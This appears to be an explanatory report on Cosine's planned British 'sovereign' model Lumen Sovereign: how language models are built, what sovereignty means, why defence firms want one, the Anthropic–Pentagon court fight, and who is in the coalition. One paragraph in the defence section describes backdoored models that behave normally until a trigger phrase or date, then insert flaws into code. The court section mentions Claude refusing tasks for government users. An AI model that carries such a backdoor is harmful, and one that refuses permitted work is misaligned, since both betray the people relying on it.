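# Sovereign frontier AI models in the UK: industry coalitions, defence aims and reliance on foreign technology

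## What a sovereign frontier model is

Lumen Sovereign is a large language model that Cosine, a London start-up, is building for British defence contractors, banks and other organisations with data too sensitive to send abroad. Cosine announced it on 8 June 2026 in *Building Lumen Sovereign*, describing it as "Britain's first fully sovereign frontier AI model", due late that year. A coalition of large companies and institutions is helping to design it, and the government has granted computing time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

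A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best capability available at the time, so a model can lose that status without changing as better ones are released. Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep using and directing on its own terms. People who use the phrase roughly agree on that definition but disagree about how much of the supply chain the country has to own.

### Making and running a language model

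A large language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers learned in training. Most parameters are weights, which determine how strongly one part of the network influences another, and people use the two words interchangeably. The finished model is a file of weights and a fairly short program for multiplying them in the right order.

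Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text and the network predicts each successive token. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the average penalty. Over trillions of tokens the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason, but at this stage it only continues whatever text it receives.

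Cosine's plan includes a middle stage, mid-training, in which developers typically continue the same exercise on a smaller, better-chosen set of data, such as code or long documents. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, as when a program it has written passes its tests. The International AI Safety Report finds that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. This is encouraging for a country with one large supercomputer, because post-training an existing model usually takes far less computing time than pre-training a new one.

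During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters from which training can continue. Anyone who has a checkpoint can continue training it elsewhere for a different purpose. Some developers publish their checkpoints, and a model is called open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. Cosine's announcement implies that Lumen Sovereign will start from an existing model, which Cosine will enlarge and train further. This saves a lot of work, but the original developer's choices of data will still affect the new model.

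Running the finished model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the network does one pass of arithmetic for each new token. Training is one long process, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model and can happen somewhere else. A bank that uses a model through an API, a connection that carries its requests to the supplier's servers, depends on the supplier for every answer. If the bank has the weights on its own machines, it can run the model without the supplier, and can even run it air-gapped, on equipment with no connection to outside networks.

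Lumen Sovereign will be a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which a small component, the router, sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If a layer has 64 experts and the router picks four, each token uses a sixteenth of that layer's expert parameters. The parameters used for each token, called active parameters, largely determine how much arithmetic an answer takes. The hardware must still have room for all 64 experts, because the router may pick different ones for the next token. An MoE model therefore needs little computation for its size but a lot of memory, which a customer who wants to run it on its own premises has to buy.

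### The layers underneath

A working model rests on several things that different companies and countries can supply:

- Chips. Large models need thousands of specialised processors working in parallel. Isambard-AI has 5,400 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, according to Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, who works at the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Britain has a chip-design industry but lacks factories to make the chips, as ai@cam's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the University of Cambridge, points out.
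- The data centre, meaning the building, its power, its cooling and the network that ties the chips together. The Cambridge brief puts Britain's energy costs for AI training infrastructure at the highest in Europe.
- Software, from the drivers that control the chips to the libraries that spread training across them. Much of it has no nationality to speak of. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, an industry body for open technology, estimates that 96% of commercial software depends to some degree on open-source code with contributors all over the world.
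- Data for training, which may include text that other models have written or translated.
- The weights. A foreign supplier that keeps them on its own servers can change the model or withdraw it.
- Staff who know how to train, repair and update the model.
- Legal control, which comes down to whose courts and ministers can give orders to the companies involved.

Data stored in one country can be subject to another country's law, and this happens more often than the word "sovereign" suggests. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American authorities can require US companies to hand over data they host, even on servers in other countries. The House of Lords Library (2026), in a briefing for peers, reports that Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, said no when the French Senate asked for a guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.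 For the same reason, when OpenAI offered British customers storage inside the UK in October 2025, the Cambridge brief called it "open to debate" how much sovereignty that delivered.

A model's developers can also work in a different country from the company that owns it. Some of the researchers behind Gemini, Google's frontier model, work at DeepMind in King's Cross, London, but the model's weights belong to Google, an American company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million, and *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick* (Martin, 2026) describes the sale as the best-known case of Britain failing to keep its own innovators.

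### Three meanings of sovereignty

On the most demanding view, a country is sovereign when it owns every layer of the AI stack. In an April 2026 speech, Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said some other nations interpret sovereignty this way and want to become self-sufficient by building everything from energy and chips to applications (Kendall, 2026, *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Martin gives France as an example. Cosine uses similar language in its announcement, promising a capability that "operates with zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", and Peter Passaro of Babcock, a defence contractor in the coalition, speaks of a "completely UK native" stack.

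Cosine's promise to avoid foreign infrastructure cannot be met literally, because the model will be trained on Isambard-AI, which runs on American chips, as The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* observed on the day of the launch. The promise can be met if "infrastructure" means only the sites and servers where the model trains and runs, since these will be in a Bristol data centre and later in customers' own buildings. The Next Web took Cosine to mean independence "at any stage", which is harder to defend. Full ownership is attractive because no foreign supplier could withdraw part of the system. But experts whom Martin interviewed said that full sovereignty would take a huge injection of cash and leave Britain with less secure and less competitive products and less say over global standards.

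The government prefers to describe sovereignty in terms of leverage. Kanishka Narayan was a junior minister for AI when Cosine made its announcement and has attended cabinet since July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* (2026). In a March 2026 Commons debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), he said a state is sovereign in a technology when it has enough "strategic leverage" to be sure of continued access to the inputs it needs and of meeting its wider economic and security aims. He compared the route there to a ladder: a country first gets enough of the critical inputs, above all chips, then buys them from a wider range of suppliers so that it can bargain, and finally builds critical parts itself. "I don't think this is about Britain duplicating every part of the stack", he said in an interview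 for City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid 'phantom funding' scrutiny*.

This is nearly the opposite of the ownership view. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness who used the same image of a ladder told a Commons committee that a country without access to Nvidia chips is "not truly sovereign", and that Britain would not be making such chips even over several years. On this view, Britain has to buy American hardware to be sovereign, whereas the ownership view counts such purchases against sovereignty.

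The weakness of the leverage view is that it has no obvious threshold. Westminster Brief's *Technology Sovereignty* reports the March debate, in which Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether a large language model had to be British. He replied that there was no "binary answer". Models were an important part of the stack, he said, but nobody yet knew whether closed or open models would end up the most capable, and Britain might need to develop some smaller models of its own. One MP quoted a House of Commons Library definition of digital sovereignty as the capacity to make informed choices about one's digital future, and objected that choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would then qualify. Onwurah later complained, in *Chi Onwurah releases technology sovereignty letter from Minister Narayan* (2026), that the minister had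 listed actions without identifying where Britain must be self-reliant and where it must accept interdependence. In October the government's own Council for Science and Technology was still urging it to draw up an AI sovereignty plan, according to Daws's *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (2026).

It is also unclear whether a domestic model provides leverage. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who spoke to Martin, advises smaller powers to do two things, build alternatives to foreign supplies where possible and find something to push back with. Lumen Sovereign would do the first. A model for British banks and defence firms gives Washington nothing it would miss, though Hazell calls Lumen Sovereign a "leverage point". Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, which Martin cites, provide leverage because everybody else needs them.

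The Cambridge brief defines AI sovereignty as a nation's ability to "develop, control, and govern" AI according to its own priorities, so regulators, skilled people and public buyers matter as well as hardware. Britain could own a model outright and still fall short if no British institution adopted it. The brief says capabilities cannot be "banked", because models and the people who build them improve through use. It concludes that Britain's current approach does "not yet" deliver this kind of sovereignty. Participants in a workshop that informed the brief rated the development of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, as very important for sovereignty and as an area where Britain is weak. Even so, the brief argues that ministers should ask which layers bring strategic advantage rather than whether to build such a model.

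A Welsh-language model from 2025 shows how much verdicts on sovereignty can differ. University College London led the work with Bangor University and Nvidia, under a project called UK-LLM. About 850,000 people in Wales speak Welsh, and there was too little Welsh text to train on. According to Gen AI Hub's *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services*, the team therefore translated more than 30 million entries from Nvidia's open datasets using two foreign open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1. The team trained the model on the Bristol supercomputer, as Keir Starmer, then prime minister, noted in Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* (2025).

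The Welsh model fails the ownership test on its chips, source data and translators, but it does rather well on the capacity test. British universities led the project and chose its purpose, supporting healthcare, education and legal services in Welsh. They also included training data that reflects local laws. Nscale, a British cloud company, agreed to offer the model to developers. The weights would still have worked if Nvidia and OpenAI had cut off all contact after training ended.

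### The word "first"

Other British developers claimed firsts before Cosine did. Locai Labs launched a model in November 2025, covered in Tech.eu's *Locai Labs launches the UK's first foundational LLM to rival GPT-5* (2025). Locai has also signed an agreement with Civo, a cloud provider, to build "the UK's first pre-trained, sovereign" language models, a claim that makes sense only if its earlier model was either not pre-trained in Britain or not sovereign. Salivio's *MOTHER AI unveils UK-built sovereign language model* (2026) reports that MOTHER AI announced what it called the country's first sovereign large language model in January 2026. Flower Labs' *Lizzy-7B* (2026), released in April, describes an open-weight model "built entirely in the United Kingdom" and also has the word "frontier" in its title.

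The most useful comparison for Cosine's Lumen Sovereign is UK-LLM, an older and less publicised project that began in 2023 as BritLLM. LLM-jp's *BritLLM*, a page from a Japanese research community, describes it as the effort to publish "the first British Large Language Model". Its results include Caernarfon 3B, which Gen AI Hub describes as the first language model trained solely on British compute. That claim is narrower than Cosine's and much easier to check. Caernarfon 3B existed by September 2025, nine months before Lumen Sovereign became publicly known.

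The "3B" in Caernarfon 3B stands for three billion parameters, which take up about six gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary laptop. The project aimed to produce free models that reflect Britain's languages and needs better than models trained mostly on American data. Gen AI Hub reports that Caernarfon 3B outperforms models more than twice its size in English, Irish, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic, but it names neither the tests nor the rival models, so the result is hard to judge. BritLLM has posted a three-billion-parameter model online, probably Caernarfon 3B or its forerunner, with a warning that it is "raw" and needs further training for most uses. On the same page, BritLLM thanks DiRAC, a British academic computing service, and a Microsoft Research grant programme.

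Caernarfon 3B is not a frontier model, and its team does not claim that it is. Beating models of six or seven billion parameters is a good result for a small model, but gpt-oss-120b, which the team used as a translator, is about 40 times its size. Size alone does not determine how good a model is, since newer small models often beat older large ones. The larger gap is between what a raw pre-trained network does, which is continue text, and what Cosine wants its model to do, which is carry out long software tasks with tools.

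With Lumen Sovereign, Cosine could be the first to produce a frontier model that a British company controls and British customers can run on their own premises. Caernarfon 3B already comes close to that description, except that it is not a frontier model. Lumen Sovereign will not be the first language model trained in Britain on British-based machines. Nor will it be the first frontier model with British work in it, since researchers in King's Cross work on Gemini. On the ownership view, it will not be "fully sovereign" either, because it relies on Nvidia chips.

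## Why defence companies want a domestic model

Four of the companies helping to design Lumen Sovereign work in defence. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, builds the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines, and Babcock maintains them. Thales UK and Leonardo UK are subsidiaries of a French and an Italian group, respectively. Most of the arguments for a domestic model come from Cosine, while the two defence companies it quoted in its announcement gave more modest reasons for joining.

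Robert Merryweather, BAE's group technology director, called the project "an encouraging example of innovation in practice" that strengthens Britain's sovereign AI capability. He said working with start-ups supports innovation across the defence industry, makes the industrial base more resilient and puts BAE "at the forefront of adoption". He did not mention secret data or foreign suppliers, or say what BAE would use the model for.

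Peter Passaro, Babcock's global director for AI and data, said the company was looking for "sovereign AI tooling" as it expands an in-house AI and data centre. He wants Babcock and Cosine to design models together that are "highly specific for the very complex defence environments we operate in". He also wants a group of British start-ups that can support Babcock's own staff. Babcock seems mainly to want a model it can adapt, from a supplier close enough to work with.

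Nobody has announced a battlefield use for Lumen Sovereign. Cosine plans to spend about a third of its computing time on software engineering and the rest on broader uses, such as simulating cyberattacks to test security, checking bank customers and suspicious payments, and coordinating clinical trials. Tech.eu also lists legal document review and healthcare administration. None of these involves choosing targets, flying drones or analysing intelligence. An engineer could use the model to write code that ends up in a weapon without putting the model itself in the weapon. For now, the case for the model rests on office and engineering work, and arguments about wartime control matter only if the armed forces later adopt it for operations.

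### Secret data and air-gapped networks

A coding assistant sends the model an engineer's request and the files around the line being edited. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, a few weeks of ordinary use can copy a good part of a company's code to them. Defence contractors often cannot allow this for classified work. In Startups Magazine's *British AI startup that's backed by Government*, Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, calls the American coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code "outstanding products" that are "legally off the table" for many of his customers. Cosine says it already works with organisations involved in Britain's nuclear deterrent.

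The need to keep code on site justifies running a model there, but it is a much weaker reason to train one in Britain. Cosine was selling air-gapped systems before it had any time on Isambard-AI. Its co-founder Yang Li said that the company had offered them to defence contractors for two years, and that the only thing missing was a model trained on sovereign infrastructure. Its customers could therefore keep their code on site without Lumen Sovereign.

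A contractor could also use an open-weight model by downloading the weights, testing them, carrying them across the air gap on a disk and running them on its own machines. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, one of the models that the UK-LLM team used as a translator, to fit on a single data-centre chip, and its licence does not ban military use. The British government is paying for a version of this approach. Doubleword, a company founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford, has a £2 million contract to give government access to leading open-weight models on British infrastructure over 18 months, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

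A British-trained model still has some advantages on a secret network, one of which is that its buyers can know what went into it. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or date, and then do something harmful, such as inserting a flaw into code. Nobody can find such a backdoor by reading billions of parameters, and testing finds it only if the testers happen to use the trigger. Buyers therefore have to trust whoever chose the training data, and a British contractor may not trust a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Lumen Sovereign would reduce this concern but not remove it, because any starting model that Cosine enlarges could retain a backdoor from its earlier training.

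Support is another advantage. An air gap blocks updates, so a model on a secret site goes out of date until somebody brings in and tests a new version. A contractor that uses a free open-weight model has to do this work itself or hire somebody with the right clearance. Cosine could provide cleared British staff who know the model well, though it could offer the same service for somebody else's open-weight model.

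### Old programming languages

Much defence software is decades old. Ada, a language that the US Defense Department commissioned in the 1970s, is common in aircraft and weapons because its strict rules catch many errors before a program runs. Fortran, from the 1950s, is still used in physics and engineering simulations. Cosine supports more than 38 languages, including Ada and Fortran, as well as COBOL, which banks use, and Verilog, which engineers use to describe the circuits in chips.

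Language models learn to program mostly from public code, which contains a lot of Python and JavaScript but very little Ada. The Ada that matters most to BAE or Babcock is secret, so no public dataset includes it. A model could learn Ada's grammar without learning how a particular submarine's software fits together. The Next Web says that most AI tools handle old languages such as Ada badly.

More training on the right code should help, which is the strongest reason for the customised models Babcock wants. A contractor could let Cosine's staff train a model on classified code inside its own buildings, which it could hardly do with a cloud service in California. It could also train an open-weight model there itself if it had the staff.

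It is hard to tell how well Cosine's models handle languages such as Ada and Fortran. Startups Magazine reports that they have beaten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek on independent coding benchmarks for two years running, but it does not name the benchmarks. A useful test would give several models real Ada and Fortran programs with known faults and count how many of their repairs pass the programs' own tests. A large general model might beat a specialised one even in these languages, since skill in one programming language carries over to others.

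### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also try to limit what armed forces do with its model. The best-documented case is a dispute between Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

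American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the US defence department had a version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 the usage policy for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the department used the model. The department did not complain at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

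That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. The department thought that no private company should have a veto over its operations. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation is for companies that endanger national security and the Act is for companies essential to the country.

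Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He issued formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and the department gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products.

The government took its reasons from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in military operations. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, an American company whose software the department uses, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic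 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes these reports and adds that Anthropic attributed the episode to a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the use.

Michael also said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its restrictions, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to request one. A general would understandably dislike this. But Michael kept negotiating, and on 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, he wrote in an email to Amodei, "I think we are very close here".

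### The court rulings

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In the early rulings, Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026) reports. The appeals court was reluctant to manage military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

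Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly everything. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that it did not apply to Anthropic. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

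The technical evidence counted against the government. Anthropic showed, without contradiction, that after handing over a finished model, it cannot read the department's prompts or alter or shut down the model. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. By the end of the case, the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

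On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny its function. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, as explained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling. On these definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain requests is manipulating it so as to deny its function, even if the company's motives are good. The majority added that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once. In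 one such case, described in Lin's order, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Judge Henderson dissented. She thought that a list of verbs including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" referred to deliberate and deceptive acts, and that a supplier that openly enforces its contract does not commit such acts. She warned that any supplier replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

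Both decisions can stand as interpretations of the different laws they applied. The government argued in September that the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges disagree about the Constitution. Lin saw retaliation for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit saw a buyer rejecting a supplier that refused an essential contract term. The D.C. Circuit also thought a hearing after the exclusion was fair enough.

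On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

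### What a foreign defence ministry can learn from it

Lin's findings offer some reassurance to a ministry worried that a supplier could switch off its model remotely. If the model runs on the ministry's own closed network, the supplier may be unable to do this, even if the supplier is foreign and keeps the model's weights secret from everyone else.

Future versions of a model are a bigger problem. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it had no "kill switch", the judges answered that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A ministry that wants to keep up has to keep taking new models, and the supplier decides through training how each one behaves. This is true of every outside developer, including Cosine. With Lumen Sovereign, any dispute the Ministry of Defence had over a new model would at least be with a British company under British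 law.

Britain would also have less bargaining power than the Pentagon, which could not get Anthropic to drop its last two restrictions despite an agreement worth up to $200 million and repeated threats. One of these, a ban on mass surveillance, covered only Americans and so did not protect people in Britain. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and a British ministry could also switch suppliers.

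Hegseth's order to contractors is more worrying for a company like BAE, whose large American subsidiary sells to the Pentagon. Read literally, the order would have made BAE stop using Claude entirely, even for purely British work. Government lawyers later told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The order therefore had much less practical effect than its wording suggested, but contractors could not have known this when Hegseth announced it.

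A British model would give BAE a fallback in Britain, but it might not help with American contracts. The 2018 law applies to "any person", so the Pentagon could also exclude Lumen Sovereign if Cosine put limits on it that the Pentagon disliked.

### The American companies the ministry already relies on

The Ministry of Defence has been buying more from American technology companies. In September 2025 it announced a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a system that runs in Britain, cut off from the internet and from Google's public cloud. The ministry presented the contract partly as a way to share intelligence with the United States more easily. The same month it announced a partnership with Palantir, with potential work worth up to £750 million over five years, and in December it gave Palantir a three-year contract worth about £240 million without competitive bidding.

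Google's system weakens the argument that only a domestic supplier can work on secret British networks. It keeps data in the country and off the internet, although the ministry still depends on Google for repairs and new versions. Palantir's software lets staff search and combine military data, and it can use language models from several developers. The dispute over the Maduro operation involved a model from Anthropic, software from Palantir and orders from the Pentagon. A customer that uses one company's model through another's software has to check both companies' terms.

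The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, which sets the direction for the armed forces, treats AI as an urgent priority. It calls for more autonomous systems, a protected fund for AI investment and, by 2027, a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Its best-known demands for sovereign capacity are for munitions factories, submarines and nuclear warheads rather than language models. It also puts NATO first in defence planning, which in practice means working closely with American forces.

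The need to work with allies is a serious objection to a purely British approach. NATO's military command bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025, and British officers in a joint headquarters will use whatever their allies use. Replacing American software throughout the armed forces would make that harder. But Lumen Sovereign is a model that can run inside other companies' software. The objection also has very little force against a coding assistant at Babcock, which no American officer needs to use.

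### Price and lock-in

Cosine also argues that foreign suppliers can raise their prices once a customer has built its work around them. Pullen promises "a far more efficient price point" than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but his company's announcement includes no figures.

Running a model on site can be expensive. A cloud supplier shares each chip among many customers, while an air-gapped site has to buy enough chips for its busiest hour and leave them idle at night. A customer with steady, heavy use might still save money, and it could predict next year's bill much more accurately.

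Using a weaker model also adds labour costs. If the best American model completes 80 out of 100 programming tasks and a British one completes 60, engineers using the British model have to finish 40 tasks by hand instead of 20, and their time costs far more than the computing. The gap could do more harm in cybersecurity, because attackers can use the best model available and will look for flaws that the weaker one missed. Where the law rules out the American service, however, the British model should be compared with an open-weight model or with no AI at all.

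Lock-in can happen with a British supplier too. A customer that adapts its prompts, tests and software to Lumen Sovereign will find it awkward to leave. Holding the weights helps if the licence lets the customer keep using and retraining them after the contract ends. Cosine has not published those terms.

### Support for British industry

BAE says that working with start-ups makes the industrial base stronger, which could be true even if Lumen Sovereign is no better than other models. Britain needs people who know how to train large models, and they learn by training them. If BAE and Babcock buy from Cosine, some of that knowledge will stay in the country and in companies that already hold security clearances.

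The strength of this argument depends on whether the coalition's members place orders. So far they have signed memoranda of understanding, which cost them little. Arondite, a British defence software company, is an example of how a start-up can grow when it has customers. It recently won a multi-million-pound Royal Navy contract and has tripled its staff to 80 this year, according to the Cabinet Office. A contractor could support British industry just as well by buying software like Arondite's and running foreign open-weight models in it.

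### Swapping models instead of owning one

On 2 December 2026, the government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite for a project called Sovereign Harness. The contract is one of the first two awards from a £180 million scheme for buying from British AI companies. The project extends Cobalt, Arondite's platform for coordinating missions, which the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use. It will let the armed forces switch between AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems.

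Software of this kind usually puts a layer between the application and the model. The application sends every request to the layer in one standard form, and the layer translates it for whichever model is in use, then translates the answer back. If a supplier raises its prices or forbids a use, the customer can connect another model without changing the rest of the software. The armed forces still have to test the replacement before they trust it, because two models can give different answers to the same request.

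Sovereign Harness is more directly intended for battlefield use than anything Cosine has announced for Lumen Sovereign. The government says Sovereign Harness will help run AI "in challenging conditions on the frontline", where a unit may have no connection to a data centre and so need a model on its own equipment.

Being able to swap models protects the ministry against trouble with one supplier. It would have made it easier for the Pentagon to drop Claude, and Anthropic's restrictions would have mattered less. Swapping doesn't help if every good model comes from the United States and the US government restricts them all at once. Owning a model, or holding the weights with permission to change them, protects against that, but the owner then has to pay to keep the model good. The two approaches work well together because a harness needs at least one model that no foreign supplier can take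 away. Lumen Sovereign could be that model if it turns out to be better than the free open-weight models.

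## Who controls the model and who checks it

Cosine makes the decisions about Lumen Sovereign, and the coalition advises it. The members have agreed to help define what the model should do and how secure it must be, but none has announced a stake in the model or the company. A contractor that wants a model nobody abroad can take away therefore has to check who owns Cosine and what rights a contract with the company would provide.

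### The members of the coalition

Some published lists of members include every partner Cosine names, while others include only those that have signed a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intended cooperation that usually creates no binding duties. In June, IT Brief UK's *Cosine assembles UK coalition for sovereign AI model* (2026) named 11 signatories and listed Era4, Haleon and the Alan Turing Institute separately as partners. Cosine's own list combines signatories and partners but omits Haleon, a consumer healthcare company. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) leaves out HSBC, but it presents its ten names only as examples.

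The coalition has since grown, with 13 MoUs now reported. It added QinetiQ, a defence research company, in July, according to *The UK Is Building Its Own AI* (Mena, 2026). Vodafone Business signed an MoU on 22 July (Vodafone, 2026). OneAdvanced, a business software company, followed in August, according to *OneAdvanced joins UK sovereign AI frontier model push* (Salivio, 2026).

| Sector | Reported MoU signatories | Partners without a reported MoU |
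|---|---|---|
| Defence | BAE Systems, Babcock, Leonardo UK, Thales UK | QinetiQ |
| Banking and financial markets | HSBC, Lloyds Banking Group, LSEG, NatWest Group | |
| Telecoms and technology services | BT, OneAdvanced, Telefónica Tech UK&I, Vodafone Business | |
| Professional services | PwC | |
| Health products | | Haleon |
| Research and other | | The Alan Turing Institute, Era4 |

The defence companies know what a model has to do before a security officer will allow it onto a secret network. They also have the old code that ordinary models handle badly, though none has said it will give Cosine any of that code for training.

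The banks can describe work such as investigating money-laundering alerts. When a bank's software flags a payment, an investigator gathers the customer's records. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so the work involves a lot of routine reading that a model could do. LSEG, which owns the London Stock Exchange, offers its experience with financial data and market infrastructure in *Accelerating trusted AI adoption* (2026).

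BT offers expertise in networks and cybersecurity. Vodafone promises only to "explore opportunities to contribute" similar skills. OneAdvanced has made the most specific offer: examples of tasks, operating requirements, testing scenarios and feedback once the model is in use. Salivio says that its software supports more than 40 million NHS patients, and that it has already developed a healthcare model with Nvidia to improve how GP practices prioritise patients.

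Only five of the 13 organisations on Cosine's June list provided a statement for the announcement. HSBC, Lloyds, PwC, Thales, Leonardo and Telefónica did not, so it is harder to tell what they will do.

Member companies can still use other suppliers. NatWest signed an agreement with OpenAI in March 2025, and HSBC signed one with Mistral, the French developer, that December. *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026) describes PwC's alliance with the Canadian developer to sell sovereign AI. In its announcement about Lumen Sovereign, LSEG argued that firms should be free to choose their technology providers "without undue restrictions". LSEG has a ten-year cloud partnership with Microsoft, which bought about 4% of LSEG's shares under the same deal in 2022. These companies seem to want a British option alongside their foreign suppliers, but that does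 not guarantee Cosine any sales.

Three members have foreign parent companies that are partly state-owned. France owns roughly a quarter of Thales, Italy 30% of Leonardo and Spain 10% of Telefónica. These stakes give those governments no obvious say over Lumen Sovereign, but details of its security design could reach a foreign head office.

The Ministry of Defence already manages the risk of foreign ownership on more sensitive projects. Thales UK makes sonar for Royal Navy submarines, and Leonardo UK makes radar for the Royal Air Force's Typhoon fighters. Before a contractor can keep secret material on its own premises, the ministry checks who owns the company and can require it to keep foreign owners away from the work.

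### What the memoranda cover

The signatories will work with Cosine on use cases, security requirements and governance standards. A use case for money-laundering alerts would have to specify which records the model may read, whether it may close an alert by itself and when a person has to step in. Security requirements might include encrypted weights and a log of every request. Governance standards could settle who may inspect the training data and who signs off a new version. Alistair Pullen, Cosine's chief executive, told Salivio that Britain needs control over "where the model runs, what data trained it, who can audit it".

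Vodafone describes its MoU more loosely, as a framework to "explore opportunities" in research, development and commercial adoption. The Next Web called the documents "memoranda, not contracts".

The timetable limits how much the members can change. Cosine announced the coalition in June and wants the model ready by the end of the year, which leaves less than seven months for design, training and testing. OneAdvanced joined in August. Its requirements could still influence post-training and pre-release testing, but would have much less influence on decisions Cosine had to make before training started, such as the size of the network.

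The public statements give no commercial terms, such as a joining fee, a minimum order or a price for the finished model. A company that has promised to buy 1,000 licences has more influence than one that has only let the coalition use its logo, but outsiders cannot tell which members, if any, have made such a promise.

The statements do not mention votes. This could become a problem because the members want different things. A defence contractor testing its own networks may want a model that writes working attack code, while a bank may want one that always refuses. Without a voting rule, Cosine either decides itself or makes two versions and has to test both.

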